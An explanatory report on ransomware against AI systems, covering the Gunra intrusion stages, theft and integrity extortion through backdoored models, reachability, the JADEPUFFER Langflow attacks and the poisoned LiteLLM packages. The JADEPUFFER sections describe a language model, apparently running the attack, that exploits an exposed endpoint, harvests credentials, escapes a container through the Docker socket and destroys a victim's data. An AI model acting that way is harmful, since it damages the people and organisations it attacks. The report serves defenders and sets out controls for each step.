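# Securing AI systems against ransomware: how attackers get in, what they can reach, and what to fix first

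## What ransomware can hold in an AI system, and what reachability means

Ransomware is malicious software, or an intrusion using it, that denies an organisation the use of its data or systems in order to extract payment. Attackers usually encrypt the files and sell the key. The earliest recorded case, the AIDS Trojan, dates from the late 1980s. WannaCry, in 2017, spread by itself from machine to machine. According to *Ransomware*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM, people now run most campaigns by hand and specialise in different parts of the work. Developers write the software and rent it out, "affiliates" carry out the break-ins for about 70% of the ransom, and brokers sell access to networks they have already entered.

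*Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the dilemma ransomware creates for managers. They can pay and hope that the attackers keep their word, or refuse and try to restore operations themselves. How hard that choice is depends largely on what the victim can restore or rebuild without the attackers' help. AI systems give attackers more to hold, such as model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as files) and the data behind them. They also add new software through which attackers can get in.

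The subject here is attacks on AI systems, as distinct from attacks that criminals carry out with AI, such as phishing emails written by a language model. NIST makes the same distinction in its December 2025 draft security guidelines for AI. An incident can involve both, for example if an attacker uses a language model to break into a training server. Such an incident is within scope because the server is part of an AI system.

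### How an attack proceeds

The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026) advisory on a group called Gunra contains an unusually full record of the stages of an attack. The bureau issued it in August with other American agencies and South Korea's National Police Agency. The advisory does not deal with AI, and Gunra's known victims are ordinary organisations in sectors such as health care, finance and manufacturing, but the same sequence applies to AI systems.

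Gunra's affiliates mostly entered through known flaws in firewalls and VPN appliances, the gateways staff use to connect from outside. At one victim, they found an administrator account on such an appliance that still had its default password and didn't lock after repeated guesses. They then collected passwords, keys and the session tokens that keep users logged in. They reconfigured a VPN appliance to read staff logins passing through it, and took over live sessions.

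With those sessions they moved into the company's virtual desktops, then to the server that controls who may log in to what, and to the desktops of IT staff. From one desktop they got into an access-control server and stole an encryption key, which unlocked the stored passwords of the company's servers. They also disabled recovery: at one victim they deleted the backups at both the main data centre and the disaster recovery centre. (The advisory is not always explicit that these steps belong to a single victim, though they fit together as one intrusion.)

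Gunra copies out up to tens of terabytes of data before it encrypts anything. In the Korean case, the targets included database servers and network storage. In the ransom note, the attackers give the victim five to seven days to open negotiations, which generally start in the tens of millions of dollars.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes much the same course for another group, Medusa, whose members also buy access from brokers and use phishing. According to the survey in *Ransomware*, a campaign can last from a couple of hours to several months. The attackers who crippled Ireland's health service in 2021 had been inside for two months. Defenders therefore often have time to interrupt an attack before any file becomes unreadable. Much less is known about how attacks begin. The EU's cybersecurity agency studied 623 incidents in 2022 and found no account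 of how the attackers got in for 594 of them, so any ranking of entry points by frequency would rest on the other 29.

### Three ways to make a victim pay

To hold files for ransom, attackers encrypt them with a fast symmetric key, then encrypt that key with a public key, so that decryption depends on a private key the attackers control. Some groups encrypt only parts of each file to save time and avoid notice. Min and Kwak (2026) point out in *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems* that this suits model files, which are very large and can become useless when a few blocks are damaged. The remedy is a backup that the attacker could not reach. Attackers also occasionally make mistakes. For example, Gunra's Linux version derived its keys from the clock, so defenders can use file timestamps to reconstruct them.

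Backups do not protect against extortion by theft, in which the attacker copies data or a model and demands payment for not publishing or selling it. The group CL0P has run a series of campaigns this way, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the group buys a flaw in widely used business software that the software's maker does not yet know about, copies data from as many of the maker's customers as possible, and sends each one a demand.

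*Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 65% of extortion claims at one insurer, Resilience, involved data theft without encryption in the second half of 2025, up from 49% in the first half. Paying seems to do little to prevent a leak. Resilience estimates that 30–40% of stolen data eventually leaks when the victim pays, against 40–50% when the victim refuses. The gap of about ten points is a rough guide at best, because the figures cover one insurer's customers, and those who paid may have differed from those who refused. Victims can test whether a decryption key works, but they can't verify that a criminal has deleted a copy of their data.

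The third form, integrity extortion, is the least proven. The attacker secretly alters a model or its data, then demands payment, perhaps for revealing what changed. Min and Kwak call this "integrity ransomware". They derive the idea from research on poisoned training data and on backdoors, which are hidden changes that leave a model's behaviour normal until a particular input triggers them. They do not identify a victim who received such a demand, and the survey in *Ransomware* also describes altering data as something criminals might do next, with hospitals as its example.

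The threat still deserves attention because it defeats the ordinary recovery plan. If attackers altered the model before the backup was made, the company restores the altered model and every file check passes. Min and Kwak therefore propose testing a restored model's behaviour before putting it back to work. Attackers could also bluff. A British cyber-insurance specialist told Muncaster of attackers who falsely claimed to have stolen data. A false claim of tampering would probably be harder to refute, because it is so difficult to show that a model has no backdoor.

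### What an ordinary company has to lose

Suppose a company downloads an open model (one whose weights are public), fine-tunes it, and lets staff ask it questions. Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the company's past customer enquiries with good answers. The company also wants answers based on its internal documents, so it keeps a search index. Software splits the documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and gives them to the main model with the question.

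The AI stack is everything this arrangement runs on, from the data to the hardware. The company could replace some parts much more easily than others.

| Part of the stack | Can the company rebuild it? | What losing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Only from backups | The basis of the answers, and often records that the business needs for other reasons |
| Fine-tuning examples | The raw enquiries perhaps, from other systems; the staff's labels and corrections only by repeating the work | Weeks or months of skilled time |
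| Test questions with approved answers | Only by repeating the work | The means of telling whether a rebuilt model is any good |
| Open base model | Yes, by downloading the same version, if the publisher still offers it | Usually hours |
| Training code, settings and pipeline (the automated steps from data to stored model) | Partly, if copies exist in a code repository | The ability to repeat the run that produced the model |
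| Fine-tuned weights | Yes, from the base model, examples, code and settings together | Computing time, then fresh testing, because a second run rarely gives an identical model |
| Search index | Yes, from the documents and the smaller model | Hours or days without document search |
| Serving software, with its libraries, instructions and safety filters | The public packages, yes; the company's own instructions and filter rules only from copies | An outage, and unsafe answers if staff rebuild the filters badly |
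| Credentials | Staff issue new ones | Disruption while they replace the old ones everywhere |
| Servers and storage | Staff can usually wipe and reinstall them | Downtime |

Min and Kwak argue that retraining costs give attackers leverage, and they cite training bills of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Those figures apply to developers of the largest models. A company that fine-tunes an open model pays a tiny fraction of that for computing. For such a company, the other burdens Min and Kwak list matter more: collecting and labelling data, adjusting the training settings, validating the result, renewing any regulatory certification, and downtime during retraining.

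Losing the weights therefore does less harm to such a company than it might seem, as long as the company still has what it needs to rebuild them. Ransomware such as ENCFORGE targets model files, but an attacker who encrypts only the weights may set this company back a few days. If the attacker also encrypts the examples and the documents and deletes the backups, the company has nothing to rebuild from. The damage depends less on the value of any one file than on how many of these parts the attacker can reach from the same place.

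Ranking these assets by the harm their theft would cause gives a different order from ranking them by how hard they are to replace. The base model is public, so a thief gains nothing by taking it. The search index is easy to rebuild, but it often stores the document passages alongside the numbers that represent them, and a thief who takes such an index can read those passages. The fine-tuned weights may reproduce fragments of the customer enquiries they were trained on. The two rankings differ most for credentials, which are easy to replace but can expose all the other assets if stolen.

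### Three senses of reachability

The FBI and its partners report that Gunra's affiliates listed active network connections to "map reachable internal infrastructure" before deploying their ransomware. In general, reachability is whether an attacker who controls one component can get from it to another. Security specialists use the word in at least three senses, and a component may be reachable in one sense but not in another.

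A component is reachable, in the network sense, if something can connect to it. Suppose the company's search index runs on a database that requires no password. A firewall blocks connections to it from the internet, but the machine that serves the model can connect because it has to look up passages. Anyone who takes over that machine can then connect to the database too.

A flaw is reachable in the code sense if the running program calls the function that contains it. For example, the serving software might include an image library with a serious bug in the decoder for one old picture format. If the service accepts only text and never calls the decoder, no outside request can trigger the bug. Analysts check this with a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) extends these maps from Python, the main language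 of AI software, into the compiled libraries bundled with Python packages. The analysis found 39 packages whose Python code could reach a vulnerable function in a bundled library.

A finding that a function is unreachable is less reliable than a finding that it is reachable. A program can choose at run time which function to call, for example by looking it up in a table, and a call graph drawn from the source code may miss that call. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) collects earlier evidence of this problem. In studies of the scanner Eclipse Steady, researchers found 7.9% and later 11.7% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code only by combining analysis of the code with tests that ran it. The result also depends on where the analysis starts. An attacker who can only send text to the service cannot use the faulty decoder, but one who already runs code on the machine can call it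 directly.

In the credential sense, an attacker can reach whatever a stored password or key opens. The job that retrains the company's model every week must read the training data, so its configuration file holds a key to the company's cloud storage. If the same key opens the folders with the weights and the backups, anyone who reads that file can reach those too, without exploiting a software flaw. A firewall around the training machine may not stop them, because many cloud storage services accept a valid key from anywhere on the internet unless the customer restricts it.

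These distinctions explain why a flaw's severity rating is a poor guide to its danger in a particular company. The usual rating, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, and its base score does not account for the system the flaw is in. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, scored 10. Yet CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) includes an imaginary product that Log4Shell does not affect, because the maker removed the vulnerable part of the library before shipping.

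CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) lists five reasons a supplier may give for declaring a product "not affected". Two of them are that the program never executes the vulnerable code and that an adversary cannot control that code. Suppliers make this declaration themselves, and call graphs are often incomplete, so a buyer has reason to ask how the supplier reached its conclusion.

A minor flaw can do far more harm than its severity score suggests. For example, a company's dashboard for training experiments might show its settings page to every employee who logs in. A scanner would probably rate this low, since outsiders cannot see the page and nobody can change anything there. But if the page displays the cloud storage key, an attacker who steals one employee's password can reach the training data, the weights and the backups. Gunra's affiliates took advantage of an unused account with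 access to both the internet-facing and internal networks, which would have had no severity score at all.

An attack path is a chain of reachable components that leads from an entry point, where the attacker first gains influence or runs code, to something worth holding for ransom. The dashboard example is a short attack path that requires a network connection to the dashboard, a login and a key. Removing the key from the page would break the path even if the company never stopped the phishing.

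MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the standard public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The American non-profit started it in 2020, and it groups the techniques under 16 aims, from reconnaissance to impact. Under movement between systems, it lists model registries (stores of finished models), notebooks, training pipelines and the databases behind search indexes as places an intruder may try to reach. It also labels each technique with a term such as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized" to show how far it has moved from theory to use.

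## An exposed AI tool: the Langflow attacks and ransomware aimed at model files, July 2026

Langflow is an open-source tool for building applications around language models. Developers lay out an application as a diagram that connects a model to, for example, a document search or a company database, and Langflow runs it. Langflow has to log in to the services in the diagram, so its server often holds keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, cloud credentials, and connections to file storage and search indexes. Companies also tend to set these servers up quickly and without network restrictions, as Clark (2026) notes in *JADEPUFFER*.

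Langflow lets users write components in Python, and it has an endpoint (a web address where other programs send requests) for checking that code. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint did not require a login, so anyone who could connect to it could send Python code and make the server run it. CISA listed the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, on 5 May 2025 as one that attackers were already exploiting, and the public vulnerability database GCVE gives 26 May as the agency's deadline for fixing it.

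More than a year later, an attacker was still using it. Michael Clark's threat research team at Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. On 1 and 20 July 2026, Sysdig published accounts of two of its operations. The first ended with the attacker extorting a database owner. In the second, the attacker tried to run ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that looks for model files.

### From Langflow to a company database

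In the first operation, the attacker sent its code through the unprotected endpoint. It searched the server for keys to AI services and cloud accounts, database passwords, and cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied Langflow's own database, which held more credentials. Then it scanned the internal network and tried default passwords on the services it found.

The attacker got into a MinIO server through the Langflow server, using MinIO's default username and password. MinIO is storage software that companies run themselves, often for backups and model files. The attacker listed the server's files, including backups and machine-learning files, and took a file of credentials. To keep its access, it scheduled a job on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's own server every half hour.

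The link to the final target is weaker. The target was a separate server running a MySQL database and Nacos, a program from Alibaba that stores the settings a company's other programs depend on. The attacker logged in to MySQL as "root", the account with full control, and Clark does not know where it got the password. The database was open to the internet, so the available evidence suggests that the attacker did not need Langflow to reach it and that the Langflow server was just a convenient place to attack from.

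With root access, the attacker added an administrator account for itself in Nacos. It encrypted all 1,342 stored settings with a function built into MySQL, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note as a new table. It then deleted whole databases. The attacker claimed in a code comment to have a copy of the data on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

Paying would probably not have helped the victim. The attacker generated a random key, displayed it once, and did not save or send it, so Clark considers the settings unrecoverable. A copy might survive in the attacker's own logs, since it evidently saw the results of its other commands. It is also unclear whether the Bitcoin address in the note belongs to the attacker. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin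 over the years.

### ENCFORGE and the container socket

After Sysdig published its findings, the attacker returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) identifies the attacker by the contact email, which matches the one in the first ransom note. The attacker again collected credentials and tried them on internal databases, but this time its main target was the machine running Langflow.

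Langflow was running in a container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes, separate from the rest of the machine (the host). In principle, an intruder who takes over a program in a container should find only what is in that container.

Docker, which managed the containers here, takes instructions through a socket, a special file to which other programs write requests. Docker's background service normally has full rights over the host, so a program that can write to the socket can, without exploiting a software flaw, have Docker start a new container with full privileges and the host's entire disk attached. Through that container, it can read or change any file on the machine. Administrators sometimes make the socket available inside a container so that the program there can manage other containers, and an intruder who takes over that program gets the same power. According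 to Clark, Langflow does not need access to the socket.

The attacker found the socket and tried to download ENCFORGE from the attacker's server, but the download failed. Sysdig later found the program on that server under a name beginning with a dot. The attacker had requested the name without the dot, which returned an error when Sysdig tried it, so the download may have failed because the attacker left out the dot.

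The attacker then wrote a series of scripts to escape the container, each fixing a fault in the previous one. According to Clark, it took 5 minutes and 24 seconds to reach a working escape. The final script contained steps to copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a trial scan, start encrypting and count the encrypted files.

ENCFORGE searches for about 180 file types, including training datasets, FAISS search indexes and the usual formats for model weights, such as PyTorch checkpoints, safetensors and GGUF (popular for running models on one's own hardware). It uses the usual combination of a symmetric key and a public key, so the attacker could decrypt the files of a victim who paid. The attacker apparently could not do this in the first operation.

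Several features would help the ransomware encrypt large model files. It encrypts only regions of each file, shuts down programs that have locked the files, and can resume after an interruption without encrypting anything twice. Clark's team found no code in it for sending data over a network, so an attacker who also wanted to threaten to publish the data would have to steal it by other means.

ENCFORGE looks like a general encryption program with unusually thorough coverage of AI files, so whether it is "built for" AI systems is partly a matter of emphasis. Its developer clearly had models in mind. The strongest evidence is the help text, which explains how to add file types to the list and gives two examples, LoRA adapters (small files that store the changes from fine-tuning) and an older format for model weights. But in an August episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *JADEPUFFER*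 (2026), Clark recalled only 20 to 30 AI-specific file types, so most of the list is ordinary. It includes Apple's Pages documents, and the program also contains a list of Windows programs to close, among them Outlook and Word.

### A decoy and an unnamed victim

The Langflow server was almost certainly a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave open to watch attackers. Clark does not call it one in either report, but he told the podcast that his team was able to "seed that system" with hidden text. In the first report, he says the attacker saved a stolen file "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it. The server also still had the flaw after Sysdig wrote publicly about the attack, which would be strange for a company's real system. Sysdig is also known to run Langflow decoys. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes how the company used them in March to watch attacks on a newer Langflow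 flaw. The attacks began within 20 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

The database seems to have been real. Clark called it a third party's server on the podcast, and the published code has customer-related database names blacked out. ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* notes that Sysdig has not disclosed the owner. Outsiders therefore cannot check Sysdig's account of the damage, which it pieced together from what it captured on the Langflow server. The first operation probably had one real victim, which lost configuration settings and business databases. Nothing in Sysdig's account suggests that it lost any models.

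There is no evidence that ENCFORGE encrypted anything. Clark publishes the attacker's last script but does not report that it encrypted any files. The script was meant to copy ENCFORGE from its download folder, but the download had failed, so there may have been nothing to copy. Clark later told the podcast that the attackers "tried to run ransomware on the host" and that no models were accessible from it.

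The program is real, since Sysdig obtained a copy and analyzed it. The route through the Docker socket would work on any server configured the same way. There is no proof yet that anyone has lost a model to the program.

### How much of the attack an AI ran

Sysdig describes the first operation as the earliest documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. Part of the evidence is that the attacker's scripts were full of comments explaining each step, including which databases were likely to bring the best return. People rarely annotate throwaway code in this much detail, but language models do so by default.

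The attacker also worked quickly. When its new Nacos account failed to log in, the attacker took 31 seconds to send a 15-line correction that addressed the likely cause, deleted the faulty account and created a new one. Clark counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code in the operation.

The most direct test was the planted text. Clark said on the podcast that his team hides the location of a file or web address in paragraphs of ordinary prose, sometimes in rare languages, and watches whether the attacker goes there. A conventional scanning program would miss the location because it appears only in the meaning of the sentences. JADEPUFFER passed this test in sessions weeks apart.

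This evidence makes it very likely that a language model wrote the code and read the results. It is less clear how closely a person supervised it. Truesec's *AI Used in Ransomware Attack* argues that there is too little information to distinguish an independent agent from a person using an AI tool and checking each step before giving the next instruction. A person could glance at a result and press a key within thirty-one seconds, but approving hundreds of scripts this way would be tedious, so the model probably worked for long stretches without close supervision.

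A person, not the AI, chose the victim. Clark told the news site CyberScoop that a person "set up and pointed the operation", in an interview quoted by HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. According to ITPro, a person also found the initial credentials. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the operator looks unskilled, partly because nobody kept the decryption key, as Scholes (2026) reports in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*.

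The practical difference for defenders is that they have less time to respond. Sysdig's Crystal Morin told the podcast that the extortion stage, up to the destruction of the database, took about 30 minutes. The attack involved hundreds of scripts and many failed attempts, so there was plenty to detect, but a company that relies on someone reading an alert the next morning would respond too late.

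### What it costs to lose a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in engineers' time and rented processors for several training runs. The estimate is hard to check because he does not give the model's size, the number of runs or the hourly rates. It also comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The range is useful as an order of magnitude, but a company would do better to estimate the cost of rebuilding its own models.

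The cost of retraining a model depends heavily on what else the company has lost. According to Clark, the hardware for one training run is fairly cheap, and the cost builds up through the experiments and engineering needed to get a good result. A company that still has its data, code and settings can skip the experiments and repeat only the final run, probably for a fraction of the estimate. The full estimate is more plausible if the company has also lost its record of how it made the model, and the cost could be even higher if it has to reconstruct the training data first.

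Clark also writes that encrypted model files "cannot be restored", but in his conclusion he says only that they often cannot. The stronger claim is true only if there is no usable backup, and he recommends keeping copies offline or in storage that nobody can alter.

He argues more convincingly that restoring a backup can lose weeks of training and data preparation done since it was made. That matters for a team that is constantly developing its models, but finished weights change only when someone trains the model again. A company that fine-tunes once a quarter and copies the weights, data and settings each time would lose very little, provided that nobody had tampered with the model before the copy was made.

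### What attackers usually do with exposed AI services

Ransomware seems to be the exception so far. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three intrusions that Microsoft investigated. The attackers stole credentials in all three and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines in two. None of them encrypted files or demanded a ransom.

One target was a LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM passes requests from a company's applications to the model providers, so it holds the keys for all those providers. Microsoft's researchers believe the attackers got in through flaws in the exposed gateway itself. The poisoned LiteLLM packages of March 2026 are a separate case. The attackers read the gateway's keys and found its database password, which they used to copy the tables containing the providers' keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its own users. They also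 installed mining software and removed rival miners' scheduled jobs.

The second target was RAGFlow, an application that answers questions from a company's documents. The attackers altered it to send them every provider key an administrator entered from then on. Replacing stolen keys, the usual response to a theft, would therefore have given the attackers the new ones too, unless the company had first found and removed the alteration.

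At the third, a workflow tool called Kestra, the attackers probably bypassed the login and created a workflow that ran their commands. They then found the Docker socket, as JADEPUFFER had. Gund and Maniath report that before the attackers started mining, they used the socket to read the settings of the machine's other containers, which often include passwords and cloud keys.

Other observations fit this pattern. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace saw a LiteLLM gateway with access to Amazon's AI service mining cryptocurrency in June. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a tool similar to Langflow, and saw an intruder steal its credentials and try to misuse its AI agent. The cloud security company Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded attacks on LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and several other services. These attacks included credential theft, mining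 and command execution, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Clark said on the podcast that Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers that use language models, and that JADEPUFFER went well beyond their typical exploitation and credential theft.

These cases are not enough to calculate an attack rate. Security companies choose which ones to publish, and a decoy usually contains little worth a ransom. The calculation would also require the number of exposed services, but Clark writes only that many Langflow servers remain open to the internet.

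A company whose server has been used for mining should not assume that the attackers could have done nothing worse. In the Kestra case, they had access to the Docker socket, which probably let them take over the whole host. They used it for mining, but they could have encrypted its disk or sold the access to someone who would.

### Where the chain could have been broken

Attackers and defenders can treat the second JADEPUFFER operation as a series of steps, each dependent on the earlier ones. The controls below come mostly from Clark and from Gund and Maniath, and each leaves a gap.

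| Step | Control that would have stopped it | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code through Langflow's endpoint | Update Langflow, and take it off the public internet | Newer flaws, for anyone already inside the network |
| Collecting keys from the server | Keep keys in a separate secrets store, and limit what each can open or spend | Keys that Langflow needs while it is running |
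| Trying credentials on internal services | Change default passwords, and let Langflow connect only to the services it uses | Those services |
| Downloading ENCFORGE | Block outgoing connections except to approved addresses | Files that the attacker sends in through the original flaw |
| Taking over the host | Remove the Docker socket from the container | Other ways out of a container, such as flaws in the operating system |
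| Encrypting the models | Keep copies offline, or in storage that the host cannot alter | Theft of the models, and any work since the last copy |

Updating Langflow would have stopped this attack at the start and is the obvious first step. Updating alone is not enough, because in March attackers were exploiting the newer flaw within a day of its disclosure. Keeping the server off the internet gives a company time to install the next update.

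Removing the socket is probably the most worthwhile of the other controls. Langflow does not use it, so removing it has no downside here, and doing so would have closed the route from the application to every file on the host. For programs that do need to manage containers, Clark suggests placing a filter in front of the socket that allows only the necessary requests.

He also recommends denying the Langflow process permission to read model folders. This protects the models from an intruder confined to a container where those folders are visible. It does not stop an intruder who has taken over the host, because full rights over a machine override file permissions.

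Monitoring would help if it can respond automatically. A web application that suddenly requests a container with full privileges is a very clear sign of trouble, and Clark recommends an alert for it. But the attacker went from its first script to a working escape in under six minutes, so the system has to block the request or isolate the machine before a person investigates.

Stopping the first operation required different controls. The attacker already had the database's root password, and the database accepted connections from the internet, so even if Langflow had been secure, the attacker could have used another machine. The database's owner could have stopped the attack by closing the port to outsiders or barring remote root logins. A backup that the root account could not delete would have let the owner recover the data without the missing key.

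## A poisoned ML library: the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library, and developers' machines downloaded them as ordinary updates. JADEPUFFER got in through a server that its owner had left open to the internet, which a firewall would have prevented, but the LiteLLM attack did not need an open server.

LiteLLM lets developers call more than 100 language models using OpenAI's request format, which it translates into each provider's format. It can also retry a failed request or send it to another deployment. Developers either import LiteLLM into their programs or run it as a shared server, called a gateway. In one of Microsoft's cases, attackers used such a gateway for mining.

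In both forms, developers usually supply the providers' keys as environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. These variables often include a database password and cloud keys as well, because a program that sends questions to a model usually also fetches documents and stores results. Python does not isolate a library from the program that loads it, so a malicious library can read all the variables and any file that the program's user account can open, including keys that LiteLLM never uses.

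Keys can also end up in logs by accident. LiteLLM described an incident dated 18 March, six days before the attack, in which an unrelated bug could copy users' keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring records.

### From a security scanner to the package index

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account at Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, on 19 March. The group used the account to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

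It also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels on trivy-action, a component that projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. The owner of a GitHub project can move a label from one version of the code to another, so a project that specified an older release by its label could have received the attackers' code.

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish the library. The pipeline installed the compromised version automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack* adds that the pipeline did not check the scanner's integrity before running it. The malicious scanner then copied the pipeline's credentials and sent them to the attackers.

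One of those credentials was a token for publishing on PyPI, the Python Package Index, where most Python developers get their libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, says only that the attack is believed to have originated with Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April, attributes the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy.

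The token let TeamPCP upload packages straight to PyPI without touching LiteLLM's source code or pipeline. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. A developer reviewing the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code existed only in the published packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, treats this kind of mismatch between source and package as the main lesson of the incident.

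The usual advice to watch for misspelled package names would not have helped either. Datadog Security Labs points out that these were releases of the real project under its real name. Three days later, the same campaign reached the Python library of Telnyx, a telephone-services company.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The two LiteLLM versions contained the same kind of credential stealer but started it differently. Importing a Python module runs its code. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in both versions the attackers put the stealer in the module for LiteLLM's gateway, so it ran when a program imported that module. A program that used LiteLLM only to send requests, and never loaded the gateway module, would not have triggered the stealer in 1.82.7.

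Version 1.82.8 also installed a ".pth" file. Python reads .pth files every time it starts. They normally list extra folders that contain modules, but they can also contain code, which Python runs. From then on, any Python program in the same installation would start the stealer, even if the program had nothing to do with language models.

PyPI's report describes the malware as running "on install", which is slightly imprecise. In version 1.82.7, it ran only when the compromised code was imported. In version 1.82.8, it ran the next time Python started, which in an automated build is often within seconds of installing a package, so the description is close enough in practice.

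The stealer searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

This means a company can't rule out harm from a malicious package by saying "we never call that function". That argument is often reasonable for an accidental flaw, such as the faulty image decoder that a text-only service never uses, because the attacker has to find a way to make the program run the vulnerable code. With a malicious package, the attacker decides when the code runs. A call graph that starts from the company's own program would not include the .pth file, because Python runs that file before the program begins.

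Not importing a malicious library can still protect a company that has installed it. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the Python library of Mistral AI, a model provider. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack told users that they were safe, because LiteLLM neither installs nor imports the Mistral library and the malware ran only on import. Not installing the library was the stronger protection. A company that had installed it but never imported it would also have escaped, but only because the attackers chose not to use a start-up file, which would have run without an import.

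Many companies could have had LiteLLM installed without knowing it. AI agent frameworks and other tools install it as one of their own dependencies, so it may not appear in a project's list of libraries. After a malicious release, a company therefore has to identify every machine that installed the package, including temporary build machines that no longer exist. An AI bill of materials can speed up the search if it lists indirect dependencies.

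### How many organisations were exposed

Published accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes and that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Quarantine stops new downloads, but some guidance treats the whole period until 16:00 as risky because it uses the deletion time.

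It does not explain the figure of about three hours in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, which puts the quarantine itself at around 13:38. Forty minutes is better supported, since it comes from the people who worked with PyPI to remove the packages. A company checking its records should still use the longer period, which ends at 16:00, as LiteLLM advises. Checking a few extra hours of records takes little effort, and an internal cache could have kept supplying a bad version after PyPI blocked it.

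Snyk's figure of about 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day roughly matches the 95 and 97 million a month given by the Mozilla.ai post and Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. These figures count downloads of every version, and one build pipeline may download the library dozens of times a day. At Snyk's rate, PyPI would supply about 94,000 copies in an average 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions that projects had requested by number, so there were probably fewer malicious copies.

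In August, the security company CloudSEK published a much larger estimate of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. Its list included Nvidia, Samsung and Siemens. CloudSEK called the figures "reconstructed exposure" and warned, in a passage SecurityWeek quoted, that they do not prove every listed organisation was compromised. News coverage often left out this warning. SC Media used the word "impacting" in its headline to describe the attack's effect on the organisations, and Krebs (2026) writes in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the attackers harvested secrets from them.

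The download rate supports CloudSEK's caution. The figure of 434,000 pipelines is more than four times the number of copies PyPI would normally supply in 40 minutes. Caches could explain part of the gap, since many pipelines can install from one downloaded copy, but the figure is not a reliable count of pipelines that ran the malware.

Police have given a lower number for a broader set of attacks. Australian investigators believe that TeamPCP hit over 1,000 organisations, exposed over half a million credentials, and stole at least 300 gigabytes of data across its whole campaign (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Comparitech had earlier linked around 500,000 stolen credentials to the LiteLLM attack. The police estimate also covers the attacks on Trivy and several other tools, so LiteLLM's share is unknown.

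### Did the stolen credentials lead to ransomware?

Krebs describes TeamPCP as a data extortion group that appeared in late 2025, put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools and extorted victims for profit. The group's malware in one developer tool steals credentials from people who write other tools. The attackers then use those credentials to publish more malware, which is how they moved from Trivy to LiteLLM.

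TeamPCP is also loosely organised, which makes it hard to trace how a stolen key is eventually used. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group described it to Krebs as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors". After the code for its self-spreading worm appeared online in May, the group offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest attack with it. The security firm Dataminr reported that TeamPCP also planned to buy any useful access the contestants obtained. The person who steals a cloud key may therefore never have worked with the person who sends the ransom demand.

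It is harder to show that any particular ransom demand resulted from the LiteLLM packages. LiteLLM's notice describes credential theft but does not report encrypted files or demands for payment. In August, Australian police charged two men as alleged "principal participants" in TeamPCP. The offences Martin lists include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime, but not extortion. He names the European Commission and GitHub as later victims of the campaign but does not link either to LiteLLM.

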